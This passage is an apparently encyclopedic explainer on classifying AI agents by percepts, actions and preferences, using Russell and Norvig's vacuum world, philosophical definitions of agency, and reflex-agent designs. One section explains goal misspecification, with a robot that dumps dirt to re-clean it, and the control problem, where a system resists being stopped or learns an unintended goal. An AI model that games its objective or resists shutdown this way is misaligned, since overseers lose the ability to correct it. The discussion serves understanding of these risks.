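# Kinds of agents by perception, preferences and action, and which kinds raise alignment problems

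## Percepts, actions and preferences

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them. Thermostats, warehouse robots and people all fit this definition. Textbooks classify agents by what they perceive, whether they have preferences about outcomes, and how those preferences lead to action. The classification helps engineers choose a design. It also matters to AI safety researchers, because two of their main worries (that a machine will pursue the wrong objective, and that nobody will be able to stop it) seem to apply much more to some kinds of agent than to others.

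### Behaviour and mechanism

Much of the usual vocabulary comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2021), which defines an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on that environment through actuators. A robot has cameras for sensors and motors for actuators. A program receives file contents, network packets and keystrokes, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying something on a screen. The environment could in principle be the whole universe, but in practice it is the part that affects what the agent perceives and that the agent's actions affect.

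Russell and Norvig's sense of "agent" is much wider than the one in current policy documents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" only for an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. Anything that meets this description is also an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, but the thermostat, which is an agent in their sense, does not meet it.

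A percept is what the system takes in through its sensors or inputs at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. An action is anything the system does to its environment through its actuators. A system's current action can depend on its built-in knowledge and its percepts to date, but not on anything it has not perceived. A table that pairs every possible percept sequence with an action would therefore describe its behaviour completely. This table is the agent function, a mapping *f* : *P\** → *A*, where *P* is the set of possible percepts, *P\** is the set of all finite sequences of them and *A* is the set of actions.

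The agent function describes only behaviour. An experimenter could in principle tabulate it from outside by feeding the system every percept sequence and recording its action. The agent program is the mechanism inside that produces the behaviour.

A third term, policy, is common in machine learning. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every situation the system can be in. If "situation" means the whole history of percepts, a deterministic policy is an agent function. Usually the situation is something shorter, such as the latest percept or the system's current estimate of the state of the world.

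A second textbook also distinguishes behaviour from mechanism, but under different names. Poole and Mackworth (2023), in *Agents and Environments*, call the mapping from history to next command a "transduction" and the thing that implements it a "controller". They imagine a program that buys a household's toilet paper. Its percepts each day are the price and the amount in stock. It orders four dozen rolls if fewer than five dozen are left and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days; it orders one dozen if fewer than a dozen are left; otherwise it orders nothing. One controller stores the last 20 prices and calculates the average. A simpler one stores a single number, a running estimate that it updates with each new price and that gives more weight to recent prices. The mechanisms are quite different, but the household might go years without noticing a difference in behaviour.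 Strictly, the controllers implement two agent functions, because their orders would occasionally differ.

### The two-square vacuum world

Russell and Norvig's own example is small enough to describe in full. A robotic vacuum cleaner lives in a world of two squares, A on the left and B on the right, each of which is either clean or dirty. At each step the robot perceives which square it is on and whether that square has dirt in it, so there are four possible percepts. It can move left, move right or suck. (Some versions also allow it to do nothing.) One simple way for it to behave is this:

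| Percept | Action |
|---|---|
| On A, clean | Move right |
| On A, dirty | Suck |
| On B, clean | Move left |
| On B, dirty | Suck |

These four rows are a policy whose "situation" is the current percept. The corresponding agent function is far bigger because it has a row for every percept sequence. Over a life of 1,000 steps, there are 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰⁰⁰ such sequences, a number with 603 digits. Yet a three-line program produces all this behaviour. *Intelligent Agents*, the chapter on the subject in the third edition of Russell and Norvig's book, gives the program: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if the location is A, go right; otherwise, if the location is B, go left. The program uses only the current percept, so it has only four cases to handle at each step.

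To judge whether this is a good way to behave, a designer needs a performance measure, an outside standard for scoring what happens in the environment. In the vacuum world, Russell and Norvig award one point for each clean square at each time step, over a lifetime of 1,000 steps. They score states of the environment because, according to the third edition of their textbook, an agent scored by its own opinion of its performance could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

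Russell and Norvig use the performance measure to define a rational agent. For each possible percept sequence, a rational agent selects the action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given the evidence in its percepts and whatever knowledge its designer built in. In symbols, if *M* is the score, *h* the percept sequence so far and *K* the built-in knowledge, a rational agent picks the action *a* with the highest expected value E[*M* | *h*, *K*, *a*]. Because the definition uses the expected score, an agent that makes the best choice on its evidence and then has bad luck is still rational.

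Russell and Norvig claim that the three-line program is rational under stated assumptions. The layout of the two squares is known in advance, but the starting square and the location of the dirt are not. Clean squares stay clean, sucking always works, and the sensors are never wrong. A move that would take the robot off the edge leaves it where it is. The only actions are left, right and suck.

We can check the claim case by case, counting the points after each action. If both squares start dirty, the robot sucks (one clean square, one point), moves (one point), and sucks again (two points). Every later step also earns two points, for a total of 1,998. No agent could do better, since cleaning both squares takes at least two sucks with a move between them, and sucking before moving earns the first point soonest. If the robot starts on a clean square and the other is dirty, it needs one move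 and one suck, and scores 1,999. In the remaining cases it scores 2,000, the maximum. The program therefore does as well as possible from every starting position, so no agent has a higher expected score, whatever the odds of dirt.

### Where the preferences are

The performance measure does not appear in those three lines. The program does not count clean squares, represent a clean floor as a goal, or predict what sucking will do. Russell and Norvig's third edition describes it as a rational program that "has no idea what its utility function is". A utility function here is a numerical scale of outcomes inside the agent.

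Changing the scoring makes the separation clearer. Suppose the designer now deducts a point for every movement but leaves the program unchanged. The program keeps moving between two clean squares until its time runs out. If both squares start dirty, it makes 998 moves and ends with 1,000 points, whereas an agent that stayed put after cleaning the second square would have ended with 1,997. The same program is therefore rational under the first measure and irrational under the second.

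A longer program for the same robot stores the scoring rule, predicts what each available action would do to the two squares, and takes the action with the best expected total, moving to the other square whenever there is a tie. Under the original scoring, its behaviour in this world would match the three-line program's step for step, so an observer who saw only that behaviour could not tell which program was running. But if the designer adds the movement penalty to the stored rule, the longer program stops shuttling without any further change, while someone would have to rewrite the short program's rules to get the same result.

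Textbooks differ on whether machines have preferences. Russell and Norvig say that machines have no desires or preferences of their own. On their account, the performance measure starts out in the mind of the designer or the users, and some designs represent it explicitly while others leave it implicit. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, call an agent "purposive" if it prefers some states of the world to others and acts to reach the ones it prefers. They say that even a thermostat has preferences embedded in it, such as keeping the room pleasant, although it arguably does not know that it has them. They also treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption. For example, it may be useful to model a drug-sniffing dog as purposive, while for some other application a dog is just part of the surroundings.

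Most of this disagreement is about the meaning of the word "preference". Nobody doubts that the person who built the thermostat wanted a comfortable room, or that the device switches a heater on and off. But the broader usage is poorly suited to questions about safety. Nearly every artefact has preferences "embedded" in it in the sense that somebody made it for a purpose, so this usage cannot distinguish the short vacuum program from the long one. In the narrower sense, a preference is a ranking of outcomes that the system itself holds and that helps determine which action it takes. Of the two vacuum programs, only the long one has preferences in this sense. The definition applies wherever the ranking came from. It may well have come from the designer, as Poole and Mackworth observe that it often does, or the system may have acquired it while running.

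### Three broad classes

On this basis one can sort systems roughly into three classes.

Some systems have no preferences and only turn an input into an output. The standard example is a compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into instructions a machine can run. In *Intelligent Agents* (a different chapter from Russell and Norvig's of the same name), Wooldridge describes compilers as functional systems, which take some input *x*, produce some function *f*(*x*) of it, and then stop.

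Other systems follow fixed rules in a continuing exchange with their environment. Wooldridge describes a thermostat's whole decision procedure with two rules. If the room is too cold, the heating goes on, and if the temperature is OK, the heating goes off. In the narrow sense, the thermostat no more ranks outcomes than the compiler does. Unlike the compiler, it operates in a loop, in which its output warms the room and the room's temperature is its next input. Its maker chose the two rules for what that loop would do. Wooldridge notes that switching on the heater may have no effect if the door is open. The thermostat will then keep the heating on for as long as the room stays cold, because it has no rule about doors and cannot compare courses of action.

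Finally, some systems have preferences and act to satisfy them. A driverless taxi that plans its own route is a fair example. At a junction, the view from its cameras doesn't determine whether it should turn left, turn right or go straight on. The taxi has to combine what it perceives with a destination and predictions of where each option leads. If a road is closed, it can look for another route to the same place, even if nobody wrote a rule for that closure.

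Russell and Norvig divide the second and third classes further, into two kinds of reflex agent as well as goal-based and utility-based agents. The coarser division used here is enough to state the problem.

### Two ways for an objective to cause trouble

Goal misspecification is a mismatch between the objective given to a system and what its designers want. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), it leads the system to pursue unintended or undesired behaviours. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) traces it to the difficulty of saying precisely what people find unacceptable. It can occur even in the vacuum world, where a robot scored on the amount of dirt it picks up does best by tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

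The control problem is the difficulty of correcting or stopping a system that has its own reasons to continue. The worst outcome is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Experts disagree about how likely that is and how bad it would be.

Bengio and colleagues point out that people could lose control of a system even if they had stated its objective perfectly, because it might learn a different goal in training that happened to produce the right behaviour at the time. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from "passive" scenarios, in which the systems do not resist. The control problem as defined here concerns the active kind.

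Systems of every class can do damage. A faulty compiler can corrupt the software that runs a hospital, and a thermostat with its two rules swapped will heat a warm room and leave a cold one to freeze. The thermostat's error is in a rule, so it produces the behaviour that the rule specifies, and the thermostat does nothing to stop its owner from switching it off. The situation may be different for a system that has an objective and searches for actions that serve it, because an error in the objective affects the whole search, and the system can compare being switched off with other outcomes. The question is which classes of agent give rise to goal misspecification and the control problem, and why.

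## The line between a program and an agent

On Russell and Norvig's definition, a compiler is as much an agent as a driverless taxi, because both have inputs and outputs. They accept this, and in the third edition's chapter *Intelligent Agents* they describe the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. One could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when its percept sequence is "2 + 2 =", but this would hardly help anyone understand the calculator.

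That position is reasonable for a textbook on design. It is less useful for arguing that a danger comes with agents and not with other programs, because that claim needs a definition that excludes some programs. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many such definitions, and they disagree about things as ordinary as thermostats. The disagreement usually comes from a single condition.

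Seven cases show most of the differences: a pocket calculator, a payroll program that calculates salaries once a month and stops, a spam filter that learned from emails people had labelled, a thermostat, a bacterium swimming towards food, a chess engine that searches possible continuations before it moves, and a company.

### Conditions from computer science

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) sought a definition of "agent" that excluded ordinary programs. They pointed out that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, every program is an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense. Other definitions of the time varied widely in strictness. One required action in the real world, which ruled out software. Another, from IBM, required only "some degree of independence", and Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program would qualify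 if it started itself on a certain day of the month.

Their own definition of an autonomous agent is a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, and whose actions affect what it will sense later. The payroll program is not an agent because its payslips do not normally affect its later input. It also does not operate over time, because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that watches a person type and corrects the text on the fly might well be an agent. Both spell checkers do the same task, so whether a program is an agent depends on how it runs. It also depends on the environment, since a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

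A thermostat and a bacterium both meet every condition. Franklin and Graesser accept both results and concede that their class is probably too large to be useful until one adds further properties, such as learning or planning. The weak point in their definition is the phrase "its own agenda". They allow a software agent's agenda to consist of goals that another agent designed into it, and on that reading it is hard to see why the payroll program lacks an agenda. They never have to decide whether it has one, because the program fails on other grounds.

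Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings offered two definitions in a 1995 survey that is also called *Intelligent Agents*. Their weak notion covers computer systems with four properties:

- autonomy: the system operates without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly people, through some kind of communication language;
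- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not only respond.

A thermostat lacks both initiative and social ability. Wooldridge and Jennings seem to have required social ability because of the engineering projects they had in mind, such as air-traffic control systems that negotiate with one another. It is odd as a general condition, since a robot exploring a cave alone would keep acting if it lost its radio link.

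The strong notion keeps these four properties and adds that people design or think about the system in terms they normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. In another survey, *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, Wooldridge and Jennings explain why criteria based only on action did not satisfy them. Even a transistor fits "autonomous rational action", where "rational" means maximising some valuation function. Yoav Shoham, a computer scientist, had suggested that the word "agent" often denotes "high-level" systems that use symbolic representations. Requiring such representations excludes transistors and thermostats, but also Rodney Brooks's robots, which did impressive things without them.

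Wooldridge and Jennings settle on the view that an agent is a system whose simplest consistent description treats it as having attitudes such as beliefs and desires, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The word "simplest" excludes cases like Shoham's light switch, which can be coherently described as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. We gain nothing from this description because we already have a simpler mechanical one. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends partly on what the observer knows. But even someone with a complete technical description of a computer would find it impracticable to use that description to explain why a menu appears when a user clicks an icon.

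### Conditions from philosophy

Philosophers have mostly started from people, and their traditional question is how a person raising an arm differs from the arm merely going up. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) describes a tension between the two fields' vocabularies, because AI researchers often speak of agents without presupposing subjectivity or robust moral responsibility.

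Donald Davidson's answer, in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), is known as the causal theory of action. It holds that a person acts for a reason when the act is caused by a desire for (or another favourable attitude towards) acts of a certain kind, together with a belief that this act is of that kind. In *Agency* (1971) he added that an event is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from John Searle that shows why this is needed. In 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Ferdinand and started a world war. On Davidson's view these are four descriptions of one action, and it is Princip's action because he meant to do at least one of those things, even if he did not mean to start a war.

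Davidson himself noticed that a desire and a belief can cause the movement they give a person reason to make without the person acting on purpose. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens, but he has not let go on purpose. For a movement to be intentional, the desire and belief must cause it in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is.

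Harry Frankfurt argued in *The Problem of Action* (1978) that an action is a movement the agent guides while it is happening, and that the movement's causal history does not determine whether it is an action. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but the car is still under his guidance because he is ready and able to intervene. The guidance has to come from the agent, so the widening of pupils in dim light is useful but is not an action, because a mechanism inside the person controls it. Frankfurt thought that spiders also act when they walk, though not when somebody moves their legs with strings, so his condition does not require reasons. It does require a distinction between the whole creature and the mechanisms inside it, and he gives no test for this that one could readily apply to a machine.

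Pacherie, in *Agency* (2026), objects that starting from human intentional action, as this tradition does, makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start instead from single cells. They propose three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

Individuality is the condition that a system defines its own boundary with its surroundings. A cell meets this condition because it produces and repairs its own membrane, while a gas in a container does not, because the container sets its limits.

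Interactional asymmetry means that the system is the active source of its dealings with the environment. The obvious measure is who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird acts although the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence do little better, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it look nearly the same for most of the way down. So Barandiaran and colleagues write *S* for the state of the system, *E* for the state of the environment and *Q* for the conditions on their interaction. Each state changes in a way that depends on both:

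d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*) and d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), where *F* and *G* depend on *Q*.

These equations treat the two sides alike. A third equation, Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), introduces the asymmetry. It holds only during certain intervals, when the system's own state changes some of the conditions, *p*, in the set *Q*. For example, a diver's muscle movements end the diver's interaction with solid ground and begin free fall.

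Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that the system itself generates. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from an individual who is their source, but no norm applies to them, so they are not actions. When a mother cat warms her kitten, there is a norm, because the kitten's body has to stay within a range of temperatures, but the mother is the source of the activity. A bacterium that swims up a chemical gradient towards food meets all three conditions. The food sustains the metabolism that produces both the bacterium and its swimming, so the swimming can fail by a standard that the bacterium itself generates.

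Of the three, normativity may be the hardest to state precisely. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) started from the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and looked for mathematical definitions that would work in simple simulated universes. He defined an entity as a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable, and noted that soap bubbles also have this property. He also defined action and perception, but not the pursuit of goals.

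### Graded accounts for machines

Two recent accounts aim to distinguish between artificial systems. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes five dimensions on which a system can score higher or lower. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many kinds of situation and maintains them despite disturbance. Autonomy is functioning without anyone's deliberate intervention, and higher levels of it require learning. Efficacy is affecting the world without someone else as an intermediary. Planning is making decisions that depend on one another over a long horizon. Intentionality is acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that a system can do this if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

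We can say without qualification that one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. Otherwise, we have to specify which dimension we are comparing. People with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, score high on every dimension except efficacy.

Agency comes in degrees on this account, but a system still needs some minimum of goal-directedness to be an agent at all. Dung tests for this by asking whether attributing goals to the system helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. A bacterium passes because it reliably avoids noxious stimuli, and a chess engine passes because it can help to think of it as trying to capture the queen. A calculator fails because it does not continually seek or maintain any state. But Dung also says that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex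 language model is to attribute to it the goal of accurate text prediction. A model that only predicts text does not obviously maintain any state either, so the calculator's exclusion is open to doubt.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for a line between spam filters and game-playing learners. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that agency requires learning. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them palatable and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. On Dretske's account, pecking is now an action, because the bird learned the link between state and behaviour, and learned it partly because the state correlates with red pellets. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and causes heating, but its manufacturer built in that link.

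Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too broad. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned from labelled examples to sort images into 1,000 categories. After training, some internal pattern correlates with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", and training preserved that link because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, yet it pursues no goal. According to Butlin, it lacks instrumental behaviour, which means producing outputs because they contribute to good performance over a whole episode, for instance by making a later reward accessible. AlexNet's outputs don't affect which image it receives next, and its training compares each output only with the correct label for that image.

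Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards for what it does, is different in both respects. In one common version, Q-learning, the system keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step it adjusts that estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

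A made-up game shows the effect. "Grab" earns 1 point and ends the game. "Wait" earns nothing but leads to a room where "open" earns 10 points and ends the game. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each correction closes half the error. The first time the system waits, its estimates don't change. It then opens, the error is 10, and the estimate for opening rises to 5. The next time it waits, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for waiting rises to 2.25, which is already more than the 1 point grabbing can earn. The system now favours waiting, even though waiting itself earns nothing, because it leads to the room where opening earns points.

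The system in this example has only a number attached to the action of waiting, and does not predict what waiting will do. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, counts reinforcement learners in general as minimal agents, and argues that those that search forward through a model of the environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. There are objections from both sides. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even learners without a model can have intent, although the everyday idea of intent suggests planning. Dung thinks that forward search shows only a high level of goal-directedness, and that reasons in the traditional sense must also be the system's own mental states.

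### Seven cases compared

In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict taken from the definition's source. The other verdicts come from applying the definition's conditions as worded. "Open" means that the conditions do not settle the case or that the answer depends on details of the system. The row for Dung records only whether something reaches the minimum, and the row for Butlin uses his 2022 account. Wooldridge and Jennings's weak and strong notions share a row because they have the same verdicts in every case here. Both cover only computer systems.

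| Definition | Calculator | Payroll program | Spam filter | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess engine | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Franklin and Graesser | No | No* | No | Yes* | Yes* | Yes | Yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings | No | No | No | No | n/a | Open | n/a |
| Davidson | No | No | No | No | No | Open | Open |
| Frankfurt | No | No | No | Open | Open | Open | Open |
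| Barandiaran and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes* | No | Open |
| Dung | No* | No | Open | Yes | Yes* | Yes* | Yes |
| Butlin | No | No | No* | No* | Open | Open | Open |

The calculator and the payroll program count as agents only under Russell and Norvig's definition, because it requires nothing beyond input and output. The spam filter meets almost as few of the definitions. It may run all day, but it fails Franklin and Graesser's condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later, because putting one message in the junk folder does not ordinarily change the next message to arrive. Whether it is an agent under Dung's account is an open question, because sorting mail accurately resembles predicting text accurately.

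The thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because the heat it releases changes the temperature it measures. It meets Dung's minimum for agency because it holds the room at one temperature against disturbances, although Shoham could fairly reply that "it switches on below 19 degrees" predicts everything it does. Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions exclude it because the norm belongs to the household, and a freezing room does not harm the thermostat. Butlin excludes it because it has learned nothing. Frankfurt's condition gives no clear answer, since a thermostat is little more than its mechanism.

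A bacterium is an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition for the same reasons a thermostat is. Barandiaran and colleagues count only the bacterium, because its activity helps keep it alive. Davidson's theory excludes both because they lack beliefs. Butlin's position on bacteria is less clear. An inherited tendency to swim towards food fails Dretske's learning condition, but Butlin also allows that goals might arise from a suitable history of natural selection, and he leaves cases outside machine learning for further work.

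The chess engine is the most instructive case for questions about machines. While it plays, its moves change the positions it will face, so it fits Franklin and Graesser's definition. If it analyses one position and stops, it is in the same situation as the spell checker. It counts as an agent for Wooldridge and Jennings only if exchanging moves is a kind of communication, and for Davidson only if its scoring of positions and its record of the board count as desires and beliefs. For Butlin, whether it is an agent depends on where its dispositions came from. Two engines could use the same search and the same scoring rule, though programmers wrote the rule for one and the other acquired it by reinforcement learning. They would make the same moves for the same immediate causes, but only the second would be an agent on Butlin's account. History may well matter to what agency is. But both engines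 rank outcomes and use the ranking to choose, so both have preferences in the narrow sense, and a mistake in the rule would affect both in the same way.

Whether a company is an agent depends on whether a group can have the properties that make its members agents. Franklin and Graesser allow an agent to consist of smaller agents. Their example is Sumpy, a file-maintenance program whose smaller agents wander through the directories, compress files, make backups and put Sumpy to sleep when the system is busy. Dung also thinks an account of agency should leave room for groups. For Davidson, the difficulty is whether a firm has beliefs and desires beyond those of its staff. Barandiaran and colleagues do not restrict agency to living things, and they list social habits among the processes that could make up a self-sustaining network. Some firms seem to be such networks, since their sales pay for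 the activity that produces the sales. Others exist only as long as an owner finds them useful, so their identity comes from someone else.

### Whether a designer's goal can be the system's own

Several of these verdicts, especially those on the thermostat and the chess engine, depend on whether a goal can belong to a system if someone else put it there. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, argue that such goals do not belong to present AI systems. They say these systems lack genuine agency partly because they work within the rigid boundaries of objectives that people programmed in advance. Butlin reports that Dretske went further in 1993 and called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing artificial can be a product of learning, although Dretske had discussed learning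 in artificial neural networks a few years earlier.

An objection to where a program's goal came from would also rule out animals as agents, since no animal chose to feel hunger. Franklin and Graesser treat evolved drives and designed-in goals as two ways of having an agenda. Dung argues that a definition of agency should be neutral about origins. He says agency might turn out to require a particular origin, but that this would have to be discovered rather than built into the definition.

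The objection might instead be about rigidity. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own percepts, and their best examples are insects. A female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times. A Q-learning program whose usual action stopped producing reward would, if it kept learning, eventually try something else. Rigidity is therefore a real failing, but it does not separate artefacts from organisms. A defender of the objection can reply that the program has learned only new means, and still pursues the reward its designer chose. That is true, but it returns us to the argument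 about origins.

A better version of the objection concerns what is at stake for the system. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that a system's norms cannot come from an observer's opinion of how well it is doing. A bacterium that swims the wrong way may cease to exist, while a chess engine can lose every game and keep running as before. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still bases agency on self-maintenance, from the simplest protocells to human autonomy. This version does not depend on where a system's goals came from, so pointing out that evolution also gives organisms goals does not answer it. A machine could qualify as an agent if it had to act to stay in existence and set its norms accordingly.

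However, it changes the question from whether a goal guides a system's choices to whether the outcome matters to the system. The first can be true without the second. In the longer of the two vacuum programs, the stored scoring rule guides every move, although a dirty floor does the robot no harm. To predict what a machine will do with a badly chosen objective, it is enough to know that the objective guides its choices, and a goal can do that whoever supplied it.

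## Agents that follow fixed rules

A reflex agent picks its actions by condition-action rules of the form "if the situation is like this, do that". It does not compare the consequences of different actions. The thermostat and the three-line vacuum program both work this way, and so do parts of many animals. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, borrows an example from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, in which hair cells on a cockroach's head respond to gusts of air and trigger running. The rule is useful because predators cause enough of those gusts.

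### Rules without memory

A simple reflex agent uses only its current percept. Its program is a short loop:

```
at every step:
    situation = interpret(percept)
    rule = first rule whose condition fits situation
    do the action in rule
```

Russell and Norvig's *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of an automated taxi following another car. The taxi's percept is a video frame, which is just a grid of coloured dots. The agent's loop first reduces the frame to a description such as "the car in front is braking", then finds a rule with that condition, and then applies the taxi's brakes. It never predicts that the cars would otherwise collide. The rules need not be sentences stored in a computer, since a few logic gates can do the same job.

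The design works only if the current percept contains everything relevant to the decision. A single camera frame may not be enough to tell brake lights from ordinary tail lights on an older car. A self-driving taxi with no memory of earlier frames would then either brake continually behind such a car or never brake.

The vacuum world shows how much this limitation lowers a robot's score. Suppose again that the designer subtracts one point for every move, so that the memoryless robot nets only one point a step once both squares are clean. If the robot can also do nothing, a designer might try other rules for a clean square while still having the robot suck when the square is dirty. The scores below are for a life of 1,000 steps, averaged over eight equally likely starting positions (the robot on either square, and each square clean or dirty).

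| What the robot does on a clean square | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always moves to the other square | 1,000 |
| Always stays | 1,500 |
| Moves right from A, stays on B | 1,749 |
| Moves unless it remembers that both squares are clean | 1,998 |

Only the last robot has a memory. The robot that always stays does well if the other square is clean, but otherwise leaves it dirty forever. The robot that moves only from A to B does as well as the one with a memory if it starts on A, but if it starts on B it never checks A. Each fixed rule has trouble because the percept "on B, clean" is the same whether A is clean or dirty, so the rule must give the same response in both cases.

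Moving at random helps a little with this. A memoryless robot that leaves a clean square with a probability of about 1 in 45 at each step averages roughly 1,955 points, because it eventually checks the other square and seldom loses points for moving after that.

Randomness helps much more if the robot loses its location sensor. It can then perceive only "dirty" or "clean", so a fixed rule gives the same response to "clean" on both squares. If that response is to move left, a robot that starts on A keeps trying to move left and never reaches B. Moving right fails in the same way from B. Under the original scoring, with no charge for moves, a robot stuck on a clean square beside a dirty one ends with 1,000 points. Russell and Norvig suggest flipping a coin to choose between left and right. If *E* is the average number of steps needed to reach the other square, then *E* = 1 + *E*/2, because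 the robot uses one step and half the time has to start again. This gives *E* = 2 and an average score of 1,998 from the same position.

### Adding memory and a world model

A model-based reflex agent keeps an internal record of the parts of the world it cannot currently perceive, and applies its rules to that record:

```
state = initial guess
last_action = none
at every step:
    state = update(state, last_action, percept, model)
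    rule = first rule whose condition fits state
    last_action = the action in rule
    do last_action
```

The new line updates the record by using a world model to combine the old record, the robot's last action and the new percept. A world model is information about how the environment changes by itself and in response to actions. For the taxi behind the older car, the record may be just the previous video frame, which is enough to detect two red lights coming on together. If a large truck hides the road ahead, the record is only a best guess about the cause of the hold-up.

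The last robot in the table has three rules. If the current square is dirty, suck; if the record has both squares as clean, do nothing; otherwise, move to the other square. Starting on A with both squares dirty, and with the charge for moves, it does this:

| Step | Percept | Record after updating | Action | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On A, dirty | A dirty, B unknown | Suck | 1 |
| 2 | On A, clean | A clean, B unknown | Move right | 0 |
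| 3 | On B, dirty | A clean, B dirty | Suck | 2 |
| 4 | On B, clean | Both clean | Nothing | 2 |

It then stays put and nets two points at every later step, for a total of 1,997. At step 4 it receives the same percept that sends the shuttling robot back to A. It stays because of the record and the assumption in the model that a square remains clean after the robot leaves it.

A world model can also make up for a missing sensor. If the robot without a location sensor has a model in which moving left always ends on A, it can move left once and record its location correctly. It can then clean A, move right, clean B and stop, without flipping a coin.

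Animals seem to use remembered information in a similar way. Cuckoos lay eggs in reed-warblers' nests, and these can be hard to tell from the warblers' own. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, suggests that a warbler could do better by also using information it can't get by looking at the egg. It could reject eggs more readily if it has not yet laid any that season, or if it has recently seen cuckoos nearby.

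None of this gives the robot a preference in the narrow sense. Its record describes the floor, and its model helps keep that record accurate, but neither ranks a clean floor above a dirty one. Suppose there are children in the house, and a clean square has a 10% chance of becoming dirty at each step. A better model would give the probability that A is still clean *n* steps after the robot left it as 0.9ⁿ, which falls below a half at the seventh step. The designer could add a rule that the robot goes to check once the probability is below a half. Even with this model, the robot would still set off at the seventh step if the penalty for moving rose from one point to fifty, because the designer chose the threshold and nothing in the robot weighs a dirty square against the penalty. Goal-based and utility-based agents use the same kind of model to predict the results of their actions, while this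 robot uses it only to estimate the floor's current state.

A less obvious case is a taxi that stores "driving home" in its internal state. Russell and Norvig give it the rule that on the way home it fills up unless the tank is at least half full. If the taxi only follows rules, "driving home" is one more condition for them to match. It looks a lot like a goal because it is not a fact about the roads, and another taxi in exactly the same place might be going somewhere else. But the taxi does not compare being at home with being anywhere else, and it cannot look for another way home when its rules lead to a closed road.

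Michael Genesereth and Nils Nilsson had already defined both kinds of agent formally in *Logical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (1987). Let *S* be the set of states of the world, *P* the set of percepts and *A* the set of actions. A tropistic agent (the name comes from the word for a plant's turning towards light) has three functions:

*see* : *S* → *P*, *action* : *P* → *A*, and *do* : *A* × *S* → *S*.

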